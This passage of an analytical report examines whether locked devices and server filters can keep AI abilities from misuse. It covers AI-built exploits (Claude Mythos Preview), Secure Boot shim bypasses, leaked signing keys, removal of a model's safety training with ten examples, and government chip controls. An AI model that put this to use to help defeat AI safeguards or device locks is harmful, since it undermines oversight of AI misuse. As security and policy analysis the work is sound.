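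Repairs are slow because each hardware maker must add the fix to its own firmware for each model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months, and ThreatRoundup gives the company's usual range for critical flaws of this type as 6 to 12 months or more. The server maker Supermicro supplies corrected firmware for many older boards only on request. Nobody had reported a real attack by early December, but ThreatRoundup noted that exploit code was already public.

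### Claude Mythos Preview and the step from flaw to attack

Attackers can't use a flaw to unlock a device until someone writes a working exploit, and early AI systems were bad at writing them. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Code to find several flaws in Linux that an attacker could exploit over a network, including one that was 23 years old. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he told a conference, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. He couldn't report hundreds of other possible bugs because he hadn't had time to check them. But Claude Opus 4.6, the model of that period, almost always failed when researchers asked it to turn a flaw into an exploit by itself.

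Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, usually didn't need the help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares it with Opus 4.6 on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for the Firefox flaws | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
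| Crashes at the two mildest of five levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Full control of a fully patched program, the most severe level | 0 | 10 |

In the search for new flaws, each copy of the model worked on a different file in a sealed-off computer. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Another copy then discarded trivial reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that could be used to crash any affected machine over a network, along with several dozen other findings.

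The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the $20,000 cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. That is too much for one owner who wants to unlock one phone, but if a thousand owners share the resulting program, each pays $20. As with the stolen attestation keys, the cost per person depends mainly on how many people can use the result.

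Mythos Preview also reduced the skill needed to exploit security flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit. Its reports of flaws were mostly reliable. Outside experts reviewed 198 of them and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

Some targets were harder to exploit. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that separates customers who share a cloud server, but could not produce a working exploit for the flaw. The monitor's developers had used a language designed to prevent memory errors, but the flaw was in a section where they had switched that protection off, as such languages allow. A service like Private Cloud Compute depends on this kind of isolation, so the result is mildly encouraging, though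 it concerns one product and one early model.

Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws used in the Firefox test, so the test measured only the ability to exploit them. For the owner of a locked device, help with exploiting flaws probably matters more than help with finding them, because descriptions of flaws are often public but many owners lack the skill to use them.

On October 27, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had developed. They included taking over a computer through Chrome after one click, taking over a Linux machine with no action by its user, and getting past an Android phone's lock screen. According to TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), the Chrome attack combined four separate flaws, and nobody had confirmed its use outside the research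 setting.

AI systems that can find and combine security flaws are a serious problem for a device that relies on several layers of protection. When flaws are hard to find and exploit, an attacker who needs four at once will usually give up, but such a system makes each extra layer less of an obstacle. An owner who knows the passcode gains nothing from a lock screen attack, but an attack that reaches the kernel from an app or a web page could let the owner alter the client.

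The security firm Calif also reported in May 2026, on its blog *$ cat bugs.txt*, that an AI audit had found 15 flaws in the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system. Three let an attacker run code remotely, five let an ordinary user gain more privileges, and one let a program escape from a virtual machine.

### The signatures beneath secure boot

All these attacks bypass the signature check. Someone who could forge the platform owner's signature wouldn't need a flaw in the device, because every device with the matching public key would accept the forged software as genuine.

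An attacker can forge RSA signatures by factoring the public number n. The toy key used earlier for blind signatures had the public values n = 33 and e = 3 and the secret value d = 7. Anyone who notices that 33 = 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then find d, because 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. A real n is the product of two enormous prime numbers, and the key is secure only if nobody can find them.

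Cryptographers measure progress in factoring with a public series of challenge numbers. In 2020, researchers factored one that was 829 bits long.

The best known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes an amount of work roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses this formula to compare key sizes with the 829-bit number. It leaves out practical matters such as memory, so the larger figures show only the scale of the problem.

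| Key size | Work compared with 829 bits | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | The challenge number factored in 2020 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 times | Some old devices and certificates |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion times | Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates for PCs; the smallest RSA option in Android Verified Boot |
| 4,096 bits | 2 × 10²³ times | Another option in Android Verified Boot |

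A wealthy organisation could plausibly pay for 200 times the computation behind the 2020 result, so 1,024-bit keys are no longer safe. Current phones and PCs are far from this danger. Even if AI made the known method a thousand times faster, breaking a 2,048-bit key would still be about 230 million times harder than factoring the 829-bit number was. A better method could change these numbers completely. The same is true of the elliptic-curve signatures that App Attest uses, whose 256-bit keys are roughly as strong against ordinary computers as 3,072-bit RSA keys.

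A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Governments and companies are therefore moving to replacements, most of which rely on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The main lattice-based US standards are ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys. NIST chose them after a multi-year public selection process, but nobody has proved that attacks better than the known ones are impossible.

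A device maker can prepare for a better attack only before manufacture, because an update can't replace the signature method the boot ROM uses. It could require two signatures of different types, so that an attacker would have to break both. One could be a hash-based signature, a type NIST has also standardised. Its security depends only on a hash function, which secure boot needs anyway.

### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

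Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually. They compare it with fuzzing, which people once feared would mostly help attackers but which developers now routinely use to test important software. A company can run an AI system on its code before release and fix the flaws it finds, leaving attackers only those that remain. But Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers may have the advantage during the transition. For that reason, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview before comparable models became widely available.

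The transition is difficult because AI can find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. When Glasswing began, Anthropic had already identified thousands of serious flaws, and developers had finished patching less than 1% of them. Part of the delay was deliberate, because people checked the reports before sending them to avoid overwhelming the maintainers. But maintainers also have to understand each flaw, test the repair and deliver it. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, says on its podcast that attackers increasingly target firmware and other "dusty corners" of computer systems, where defenders see little of what happens. EDK II's network code, which had no maintainer for three years, was one of these.

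Defenders can avoid some of the repair work by removing code. In October 2026, Claude flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects as part of an effort to reduce their attack surface, the code that an attacker can reach. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." In 2025, GRUB2's maintainers also changed the bootloader to disable some of its modules when Secure Boot is on. A single-purpose assistant can leave out far more code than a PC can, including network boot.

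Secrecy is a weaker defence than it used to be. Researchers normally keep a flaw private until a fix is ready, assuming that others are unlikely to find it in the meantime. But Anthropic's model found the EDK II flaw, which people had missed for 18 years, about four months after Google's did and before any public fix. ThreatRoundup reports that the project's maintainers now see little value in keeping such flaws secret, because someone else's AI can rediscover them cheaply. One shared discovery isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

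Publishing a fix protects the devices that install it, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into exploits, and could work on programs whose source code is secret. An owner who wants to bypass a device's lock could decline updates, wait for the platform owner to publish a fix, and have an AI system work out which flaw it repaired.

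The defenders' advantage largely disappears for the boot ROM. The platform owner can audit this code as often as it likes before manufacture, but can't repair it afterwards. Suppose the finished design contains three flaws and the audit catches each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets into the chip is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

If owners and researchers, with better models every year, then have a 30% chance per year of finding a flaw that survived, the chance that they find it within seven years is

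1 − 0.7⁷ = 92%.

These probabilities are invented, but the two situations do differ. A flaw found in ordinary software in the third year leads to a patch, while one found in the boot ROM exposes every device of that model for as long as people use it.

A boot ROM is easier to audit partly because it is tiny. OpenBSD has millions of lines of code, so a search with the same budget as the OpenBSD one could go over a boot ROM many times. The company also has the source code and the chip's design, which an outsider has to extract or reconstruct. An AI system could both search for mistakes and write a proof. A thorough search now costs very little compared with designing a processor, so a platform owner has little excuse for skipping it.

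Reading the code isn't enough, however. The flaw behind usbliter8 came from the way a USB controller and the chip's memory protection interacted, so an audit would have to include the hardware. The Xbox attack worked by disturbing the chip's voltage and didn't depend on a mistake in the code. None of the AI experiments described here involved that kind of attack, and nothing in them suggests that a better code audit would stop it.

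### Restricting access to the tools that break restrictions

The proposal is partly circular. Its locks are meant to keep the dangerous abilities of large AI models away from people who would misuse them, and one of those abilities is breaking such locks. An owner can't easily get a model's help to break the locks while they work, but if some fail, the model can help break the rest.

Companies already restrict such tools to some extent, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. These restrictions depend on filters on the company's server rather than on the locked device, because an owner can reach the company's AI services from an ordinary computer. The filters have the same difficulty with security research as with the nurse and the poisoner, since an engineer auditing a bootloader and an owner trying to break it can send identical code with an identical question. A company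 can give verified researchers wider access, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but that leaves out many honest people, including independent researchers such as those who found the r1's excessive logging.

The other limit is time, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones. Once an open-weight model can find and exploit flaws as well as Mythos Preview, no company can filter what its users ask. If the lag is eight months and the platform owner finishes its boot ROM a year before the device goes on sale, then four months before the sale date anyone can download a model as good as the one that audited the boot ROM. During the seven years that people use the device, anyone will be able to download much better models.

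The platform owner can keep its lead in software it can update, because it can audit each new version with the latest model and fix the flaws it finds before open-weight models catch up. But the fixes have to reach devices within those eight months. For server firmware, Anthropic estimates that this takes 6 to 12 months or more, which would use up most or all of that time.

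## Platform owners: patching, revocation and power over access

A trust chain makes the platform owner responsible for delivering fixes, guarding its signing keys, checking what it signs, revoking approved software that turns out to be unsafe, supporting old devices and telling people when something goes wrong. Companies have failed at each of these jobs, mostly through neglect rather than broken cryptography.

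### Leaked keys and careless signatures

In 2023 an extortion group stole files from the PC maker MSI and published them. The firmware security company Binarly found private signing keys among them, including some for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware against a key hash stored in the chip's fuses. Anyone with such a key can sign firmware that the affected MSI machines will accept. MSI can't replace the key in PCs it has already sold, because nobody can change the fuses.

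A year later Binarly reported a more careless failure, which it named PKfail. The firmware supplier AMI had given PC makers a sample key for development, with "DO NOT TRUST" in its name. Manufacturers sold hundreds of models with this key as the master key for Secure Boot, and the private half had leaked online. Phone makers have lost control of keys too. In 2022 Google disclosed that malware authors had signed apps with keys belonging to Samsung, LG and MediaTek, keys that can give an app the same privileges as Android itself.

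Protecting a signing key does little good if the company signs unsafe programs. Microsoft signs start-up software submitted by other companies, and the vast majority of PCs will run what it signs because most manufacturers build its certificates into their machines. The Slovak security company ESET has repeatedly found signed programs that defeat this check. One, disclosed in January 2025, was part of several companies' system recovery tools and contained its own loader, which ran unsigned programs, so by signing it Microsoft had in effect approved everything the loader could run.

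### Eleven forgotten bootloaders

In 2026 ESET reported eleven more such programs. All were old versions of the shim, a small bootloader that lets Linux start on PCs with Secure Boot on. Microsoft can't practically sign every update to every version of Linux, so it signs a shim once. The shim contains a certificate from the company that built it, which it uses to check the next bootloader, usually GRUB2. That bootloader then checks the kernel.

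A PC's firmware keeps one list of allowed certificates and hashes and another of forbidden ones. It starts a program only if the first list covers it and the second does not. The eleven shims passed both tests because Microsoft had signed them under its 2011 certificate for other companies' software and nobody had added them to the forbidden list.

CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) traces the vulnerable shims to several versions of Linux, a disk-wiping tool, PC diagnostic software and an exam system from Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. An attacker could bring a copy of an old shim to any PC that trusted the 2011 certificate, whatever operating system it used and even if none of these products were installed. ESET estimates that most PCs with modern firmware trusted that certificate. Windows 11 Secured-core PCs, a class with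 stricter settings, should have it switched off by default.

The shims were dangerous mainly because of the other programs they trusted. Each accepted anything from a handful of programs to nearly a hundred, dated from 2013 to 2025. Many of these had well-known flaws, so, as ESET put it, "no new vulnerability is needed to bypass UEFI Secure Boot". ESET demonstrated this using Oracle's shim, which accepted a copy of GRUB2 that could still load unsigned code, a feature its developers should have removed from any version meant for Secure Boot. The attack did not rely on a memory error and required little skill.

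The attacker needs administrator rights on the PC or the ability to change how it starts. A thief or a virus has to obtain that access, but the owner already has it.

Old shims also undermine a newer method of revocation. The older method, the forbidden list, identifies individual files, and the firmware has little room for it. According to figures from Red Hat's bootloader team, quoted by ESET, the 2020 response to a GRUB2 flaw called BootHole added 150 hashes and three certificates to the list, taking up 10 of the 32 kilobytes usually available. With earlier entries, the list came to almost 15 kilobytes, which left room for only one more 10-kilobyte addition.

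Developers therefore saved space by introducing minimum version numbers, much like Android's rollback index. But the shim enforces these minimums, not the firmware, and shims older than version 15.3 don't check them, so an attacker who can substitute an older shim can bypass them.

Measured boot could still expose the substitution to a service that checks the full measurements, but not to one that checks only whether Secure Boot is on.

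### How long the repair took

ESET sent its findings to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, on February 16. The parties first agreed to revoke the shims and publish on May 19, then postponed both to June 9. The revocation therefore came

12 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 9 = 113 days

after the report, counting the rest of February, all of March, April and May, and nine days of June. The postponement accounts for 21 of them.

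Part of the delay came from the number of companies involved. CERT/CC says it notified 38 companies and projects, most of them in February. It contacted four suppliers of the affected products in April and two more on May 18, about three weeks before publication. By mid-July its notice contained statements from only four of the 38. Two of the four, AMI and the PC maker Gigabyte, said their own firmware didn't include the shims but acknowledged that their machines could still run them.

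A PC remains exposed until it installs the revocation. If that takes d days, the total after ESET's report is 113 + d. Suppose 70% of PCs install it after a week, 20% after 60 days and 10% after 180 days. The average delay is

0.7 × 7 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 180 = 34.9 days,

which brings the average exposure to about 148 days. These shares are invented, but they show how much a few slow machines matter, since the slowest tenth contributes more than half of the average delay. ESET waited until July 14, 35 days after the revocation, to publish its full account. CERT/CC's notice had named the affected products and given their hashes on June 9, however, so attackers already knew which files to look for.

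The shims had been dangerous for far longer than 113 days. The project's developers had fixed one of the flaws about a decade earlier and described it clearly in their public code, but it had no CVE number, the identifier that companies use to track security problems, until ESET's report. The German company baramundi was still distributing a shim without the fix in a 2024 release of its management software. The 113 days were only about 3% of the roughly ten-year delay, so a faster response to reports would help less than a complete record of what Microsoft has signed. Public records of approved shims go back only to 2017, and ESET warns that nobody can reliably say how many older shims PCs still trust.

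If the owner of an AI-access device is the attacker, they control when the revocation is installed and may never install it. The service can refuse devices that haven't installed it, because a TPM also records the contents of Secure Boot's lists of allowed and revoked software. But honest people who haven't updated their devices would lose access too. A maker that signs only its own software can avoid much of this problem, because a dedicated assistant doesn't have to accept another company's bootloader and the maker can keep a complete list of the versions it has released.

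### Why revocation can stop a machine from starting

Revocation makes a device reject software it used to accept. If the device still depends on that software, it won't start. CERT/CC therefore tells administrators to test each revocation and install new certificates and bootloaders before revoking the old ones. If they revoke first, the firmware may reject even the replacements.

Microsoft ran into a related problem in August 2024, when a Windows update raised the minimum version for shims. The company had meant to exclude PCs that had both Windows and Linux, but the update reached some of them, and they would no longer start Linux.

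ESET expects Microsoft to make a larger revocation, of the 2011 certificate behind its own Windows boot software, because malware called BlackLotus exploited old programs signed under it. Any PC that still starts with such a program will need a newer one first, and old recovery drives and installation discs will stop working. Revoking the certificate too soon could disable working computers, including many whose owners don't know about Secure Boot, but waiting gives attackers more time.

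The maker of a dedicated assistant has fewer combinations of hardware and software to test. But if all its devices run the same bootloader, one mistaken revocation could disable every unit it has sold. The maker could reduce this risk by sending the revocation to a small share of devices first and raising each device's minimum version only after that device has started with the new software, as Android does.

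### The certificates that expired in 2026

The 2011 certificates expired in 2026. Notebookcheck gives the dates as June 24 for the certificate that authorises changes to the allowed and forbidden lists, June 27 for the one that covers other companies' software, and October 19 for the one that covers Windows.

The certificate's expiry did not block the eleven shims. PC firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature, so a program signed under an expired certificate keeps running until someone explicitly forbids it. If firmware enforced the date, every PC that depended on the certificate for other companies' software could have failed to start on June 27. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) confirms that PCs without the replacement certificates, issued in 2023, still start normally and install ordinary updates. But they no longer receive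 fixes for the start-up software or additions to the forbidden list.

Microsoft can't add new revocations to a PC that missed the change, so the PC's start-up protection gets weaker every time researchers find another bad program. This can benefit someone who wants to keep using an old bootloader.

Most home PCs receive the new Secure Boot certificates automatically, but some need new firmware from the manufacturer. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the manufacturer typically owns the key at the top of the hierarchy, and Microsoft's key is one level below. The manufacturer may offer the necessary firmware only for models it still supports. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* adds that Windows 10 PCs don't receive the certificates unless they are enrolled in Microsoft's extended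 updates. Many of these machines still work well but are no longer supported.

Another set of certificates, which PCs use to confirm that they are connecting to the real Windows Update servers, expires on May 17 and June 19, 2027. Most PCs will get replacements through monthly updates, but Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that some versions of Windows need action from IT staff. A PC that can't reach the update servers can't get later repairs from them.

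An AI-access device could have the same problem if it sits in a warehouse or a drawer for years. Its maker needs to plan how an old unit will get new certificates once all the certificates it trusts have expired.

### What the law now requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act turns several of these jobs into legal duties for companies that sell connected products there. Its reporting rules took effect on September 11, 2026, and most of the rest applies from December 11, 2027. Britain's much narrower rules, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, have applied since April 29, 2024.

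| Subject | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK product security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting exploited flaws | Early warning within 24 hours, since September 2026 | No equivalent |
| Length of support | At least five years, or the expected period of use if shorter, from December 2027 | No minimum |
| Telling buyers when support ends | Month and year at the time of purchase, from December 2027 | The company must publish the end date |
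| Availability of security updates | At least ten years after release, or the rest of the support period if longer, from December 2027 | No equivalent |
| Ordinary laptops | Covered | Mostly exempt |

The EU reporting duty applies when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred. The manufacturer then has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for a flaw, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Reports go through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to national response teams. Those teams may delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances. A supplementary regulation adopted in December 2025 sets the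 conditions, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Rabbit and Rabbitude disagreed about when Rabbit became aware of the leaked r1 keys. A similar dispute in the EU today could determine whether the company had broken the law.

The duty to report also covers products sold before December 2027, but the other requirements apply to those products only if the manufacturer later makes a substantial modification. If OpenAI starts selling its speaker in Europe early in 2027, the first units could be exempt from the five-year rule, but units placed on the market after the deadline would have to comply. The Act also lists general-purpose virtual assistants for the home, operating systems and boot managers among its "important" products, which need a stricter assessment before sale.

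These rules wouldn't have forced Microsoft to revoke the shims sooner. Neither ESET nor CERT/CC reported a real attack that used them, so the 24-hour duty wouldn't have applied. From December 2027 manufacturers will have to repair flaws "without delay", but the Act doesn't set a number of days.

### Rules written to protect the owner

None of these rules requires a platform owner to stop people from misusing their own devices. The Cyber Resilience Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used in a system "without permission of the system owner". A manufacturer must therefore report a boot flaw once it learns that a spy has used it on someone else's phone, but the definition doesn't cover owners who use the same flaw to alter an AI app on their own phones, however many do so.

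The company would probably have to report a leaked signing key, however, even if the only people known to have used it were unlocking their own devices. The definition of a severe incident covers events that could lead to malicious code running on a product, as a leaked key clearly could, and it doesn't mention the owner's permission.

The Act's security requirements also protect the owner's control over the product. A product has to protect its data, programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", whereas the AI proposal has to prevent some changes that the user wants. The manufacturer should normally install security updates automatically, but it must give the user an easy way to turn this off. In Europe, an AI company therefore can't rely on forcing every device to update. It could still refuse service to outdated devices, because the requirement covers the product's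 update settings, not who may use an online service.

The Act requires manufacturers to warn users if "reasonably foreseeable misuse" could create a significant cybersecurity risk. But it defines that risk in terms of security incidents, and the definition doesn't cover a correctly working assistant that gives a poisoner useful advice. The British rules deal with passwords, contacts for reporting flaws and support dates, and don't address the owner's intentions either.

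These laws would still help the proposal indirectly. Longer support would leave fewer devices with known flaws, and prompt reporting would help AI companies decide which devices to refuse. But a government that wanted devices to resist their owners would need a separate law, and would have to reconcile it with requirements that give users control.

### Google's reCAPTCHA and the dispute over approved phones

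Platform owners also decide which other systems count as trustworthy. One example is Google's reCAPTCHA, which many websites use to distinguish people from bots. According to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026), the new version can prompt a visitor to scan a QR code with a phone when it detects suspicious activity. To complete the check, an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, Google's background software. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, doesn't include it, so its users fail the check by default.

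The change is meant to stop bots. AI can now solve many of reCAPTCHA's old picture puzzles, while a bot on a server has no phone to scan the code with. But bot operators can buy phones. If a $60 phone lasts a year and passes 200 checks a day, each check costs less than a tenth of a cent. If Google limits the phone to five checks a day, each costs about three cents. Most of the protection therefore comes from counting how often each phone is used, which doesn't depend on whether the phone runs Google's version of Android. The operating system matters more for detecting automation on the phone itself.

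EFF sees the new check as a way to protect Google's market position. It points out that Google has lost three federal antitrust cases, and argues that dominant companies use technical barriers to keep out compatible rivals. It also says that people got rid of pop-up advertisements by installing software that blocked them, not by persuading websites to stop. If a website can inspect a visitor's device and turn it away, EFF argues, it can require the visitor to remove such software. EFF adds that people with epilepsy or poor eyesight rely on similar tools to make pages readable.

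Google's antitrust record is a good reason not to let Google alone judge other companies' systems, but it isn't evidence that this check was designed to exclude them. Android's hardware attestation identifies the operating system and the app, not every browser add-on. EFF's worry about blocking software therefore depends on how far such checks expand, but its objection that they exclude independent systems already applies.

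GrapheneOS complains more specifically that apps relying on Play Integrity are "enforcing Google's business interests rather than security", because the service excludes GrapheneOS for not licensing Google's apps. Google's own definitions give this argument some support, since a certified phone can pass the device level after years without security updates, while a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS fails.

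GrapheneOS proposes that services use Android's hardware attestation directly. A service could then accept the signing key of any operating system that meets its security standard. GrapheneOS publishes its keys for 21 Pixel devices, listing only devices that still receive proper security updates. The service would still need Google's list of revoked attestation keys, but Google would no longer decide which operating systems pass.

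This would suit an AI-access device better than Schoen's Owner Override, because the owner couldn't make the phone lie about its software. GrapheneOS keeps Android's separation between apps and starts only approved code when the bootloader is locked. A server could therefore detect an altered client on GrapheneOS much as it would on an official system. If someone built a version of Android that let owners change any app, the server could refuse it for that reason, not because the developer lacked a contract with Google.

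The drawback is that each service would have to assess new systems, follow their updates and remove those that fell behind. A bank or a large AI company could manage this, but a small developer would probably keep using Google's ready-made verdict. An independent body could maintain a shared list of approved systems and publish its reasons for each decision. It would have to set one standard for protecting the owner and another for preventing the owner from modifying the system, because a system that protects its owner very well may also let the owner modify everything. The first standard would be enough for a bank trying to keep thieves out of its app, but an AI company that wanted to stop altered clients would need the second.

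### The right to alter a device, and to study it

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act is the main legal obstacle for an owner who wants to change a locked device. It prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to copyrighted work, including the software on a phone. The Library of Congress grants exemptions every three years. Its October 2024 rule allows owners to bypass locks on phones, tablets, smart televisions and voice assistants to run lawfully obtained software. A dedicated AI speaker would probably count as a voice assistant.

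The exemption protects the owner's choice of software but not what the owner then does with it. It also doesn't oblige an AI company to serve the altered device, so an American owner may be free to unlock an assistant and then find that it no longer works.

The exemptions cover bypassing a lock but not distributing tools made for that purpose. The restriction on distribution may be more useful to a platform owner than the one on bypassing, because a shared tool lets thousands of people use an attack that one person developed. But it also creates legal risk for researchers who publish working code to prove that a flaw is real. EFF warns that similar legal protections make it risky to modify apps.

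A separate exemption lets researchers bypass locks on lawfully acquired devices to test security in good faith, provided that they take care to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to bring charges for such research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to publish a contact address for reports of flaws and to follow a policy for handling them. It also lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily to the authorities. The new reporting website doesn't accept voluntary reports yet, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), so independent researchers still have to use other channels.

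A right to open the device doesn't include a right to test the model on the company's server. During the 2024 review, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because the obstacles they described came from companies' control over their own services, such as the power to suspend accounts, rather than from section 1201. Device attestation would strengthen that control, since a company could refuse a researcher's device as well as their account. Apple's research environment for Private Cloud Compute avoids part of the problem because researchers can use it without access to the live service.

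## Models that run on the owner's own hardware

Refusing a device or closing an account limits misuse only while the owner needs the company's server, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a desktop PC doesn't. This is the only one of the five routes to misuse that avoids both the locked device and the company.

Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make local models easy to install. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that these programs separate the use of a model from the monitoring that cloud services allow. Nobody can filter or count the requests on a server, or ban the person who sends them. Microsoft similarly warns that business systems running AI without a connection to the cloud can't rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation.

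Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but owners can train the refusals away. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's retraining service, so the weakness isn't unique to open models. But OpenAI can screen what customers submit for retraining or withdraw the service, and no one can do either for a downloaded copy.

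### What fits on one graphics card

The main limit on a home computer is memory. To run at a useful speed, a model's parameters should fit in the memory of the graphics card, and the space they need is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory (Osman, 2026, *The Desktop Frontier*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the card can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but people who run models at home commonly round parameters to fewer bits to save memory, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

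| Bits per parameter | Memory for 40 billion parameters | Fits in 32 GB? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 GB | No |
| 8 | 40 GB | No |
| 4 | 20 GB | Yes, with 12 GB left for the conversation and other working data |

The largest open-weight models are far too large for a consumer graphics card. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1,400 GB, which would require the memory of 44 RTX 5090s. At $2,500 each, the cards would cost $110,000, not including the machines to hold them. A criminal group could afford this, but few individuals could. Individuals could rent servers instead, but the rental company would then have a record of them as customers.

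Smaller models are more of a threat to the proposal because so many people can run them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Osman expects that in about 18 months the same card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model. A limit on memory wouldn't be a lasting limit on ability, because the models that fit on a given card keep improving.

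### How long a lock keeps a new ability scarce

Researchers disagree about how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, partly because they use different tests. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a longer lag on the tests with private questions. Those tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a separate estimate for cybersecurity, from October 2026.

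| Models compared with the best closed ones | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, Epoch AI's general index | 4 months |
| Best open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Best open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

A locked device and a guarded server can keep a new ability away from a determined person for roughly four to twelve months. This gives companies time to fix their software before open-weight models can find its flaws. The lock also stays useful as models improve, because there will always be newer abilities to protect.

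The lock adds almost no protection against the misuse of abilities that local models already have. The Iranian influence operators whom OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT to polish articles, which a model running on a gaming graphics card can do well enough. If they had used a local model instead, OpenAI would have had no records to investigate.

Some people will still use the handheld assistant because it is convenient or because they don't have a powerful computer. The lock might stop some of them from altering the client, but it is much less likely to stop someone who plans for weeks and has $2,500 to spend.

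### Plan A and the consumer chip

If software can't close this route, governments might try to close it through the chips that run the models. The most detailed recent plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The project recommends this scenario rather than predicting it.

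Plan A's chip rules, which Scott Alexander sets out in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, apply mainly to industry. Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would register with a government and accept inspections. The chips in data centres would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either of the plan's two governments halt their work. Most AI chips are in enormous buildings that are hard to hide, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips.

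The plan doesn't restrict phones and home computers at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, meaning one as capable as the best of its time. Nobody could do that secretly. The danger would grow if factories made many more consumer devices. Under the plan, if production seemed on track to roughly double, governments might limit it with tradable permits, redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or do both and exempt the redesigned chips from the limit. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven boom could make that happen sooner.

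One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Plan A relied too much on superhuman AI needing vast computing power, because researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce it on modest hardware. Plan A includes measures to slow such discoveries, but the commenter also wanted restrictions on publishing them.

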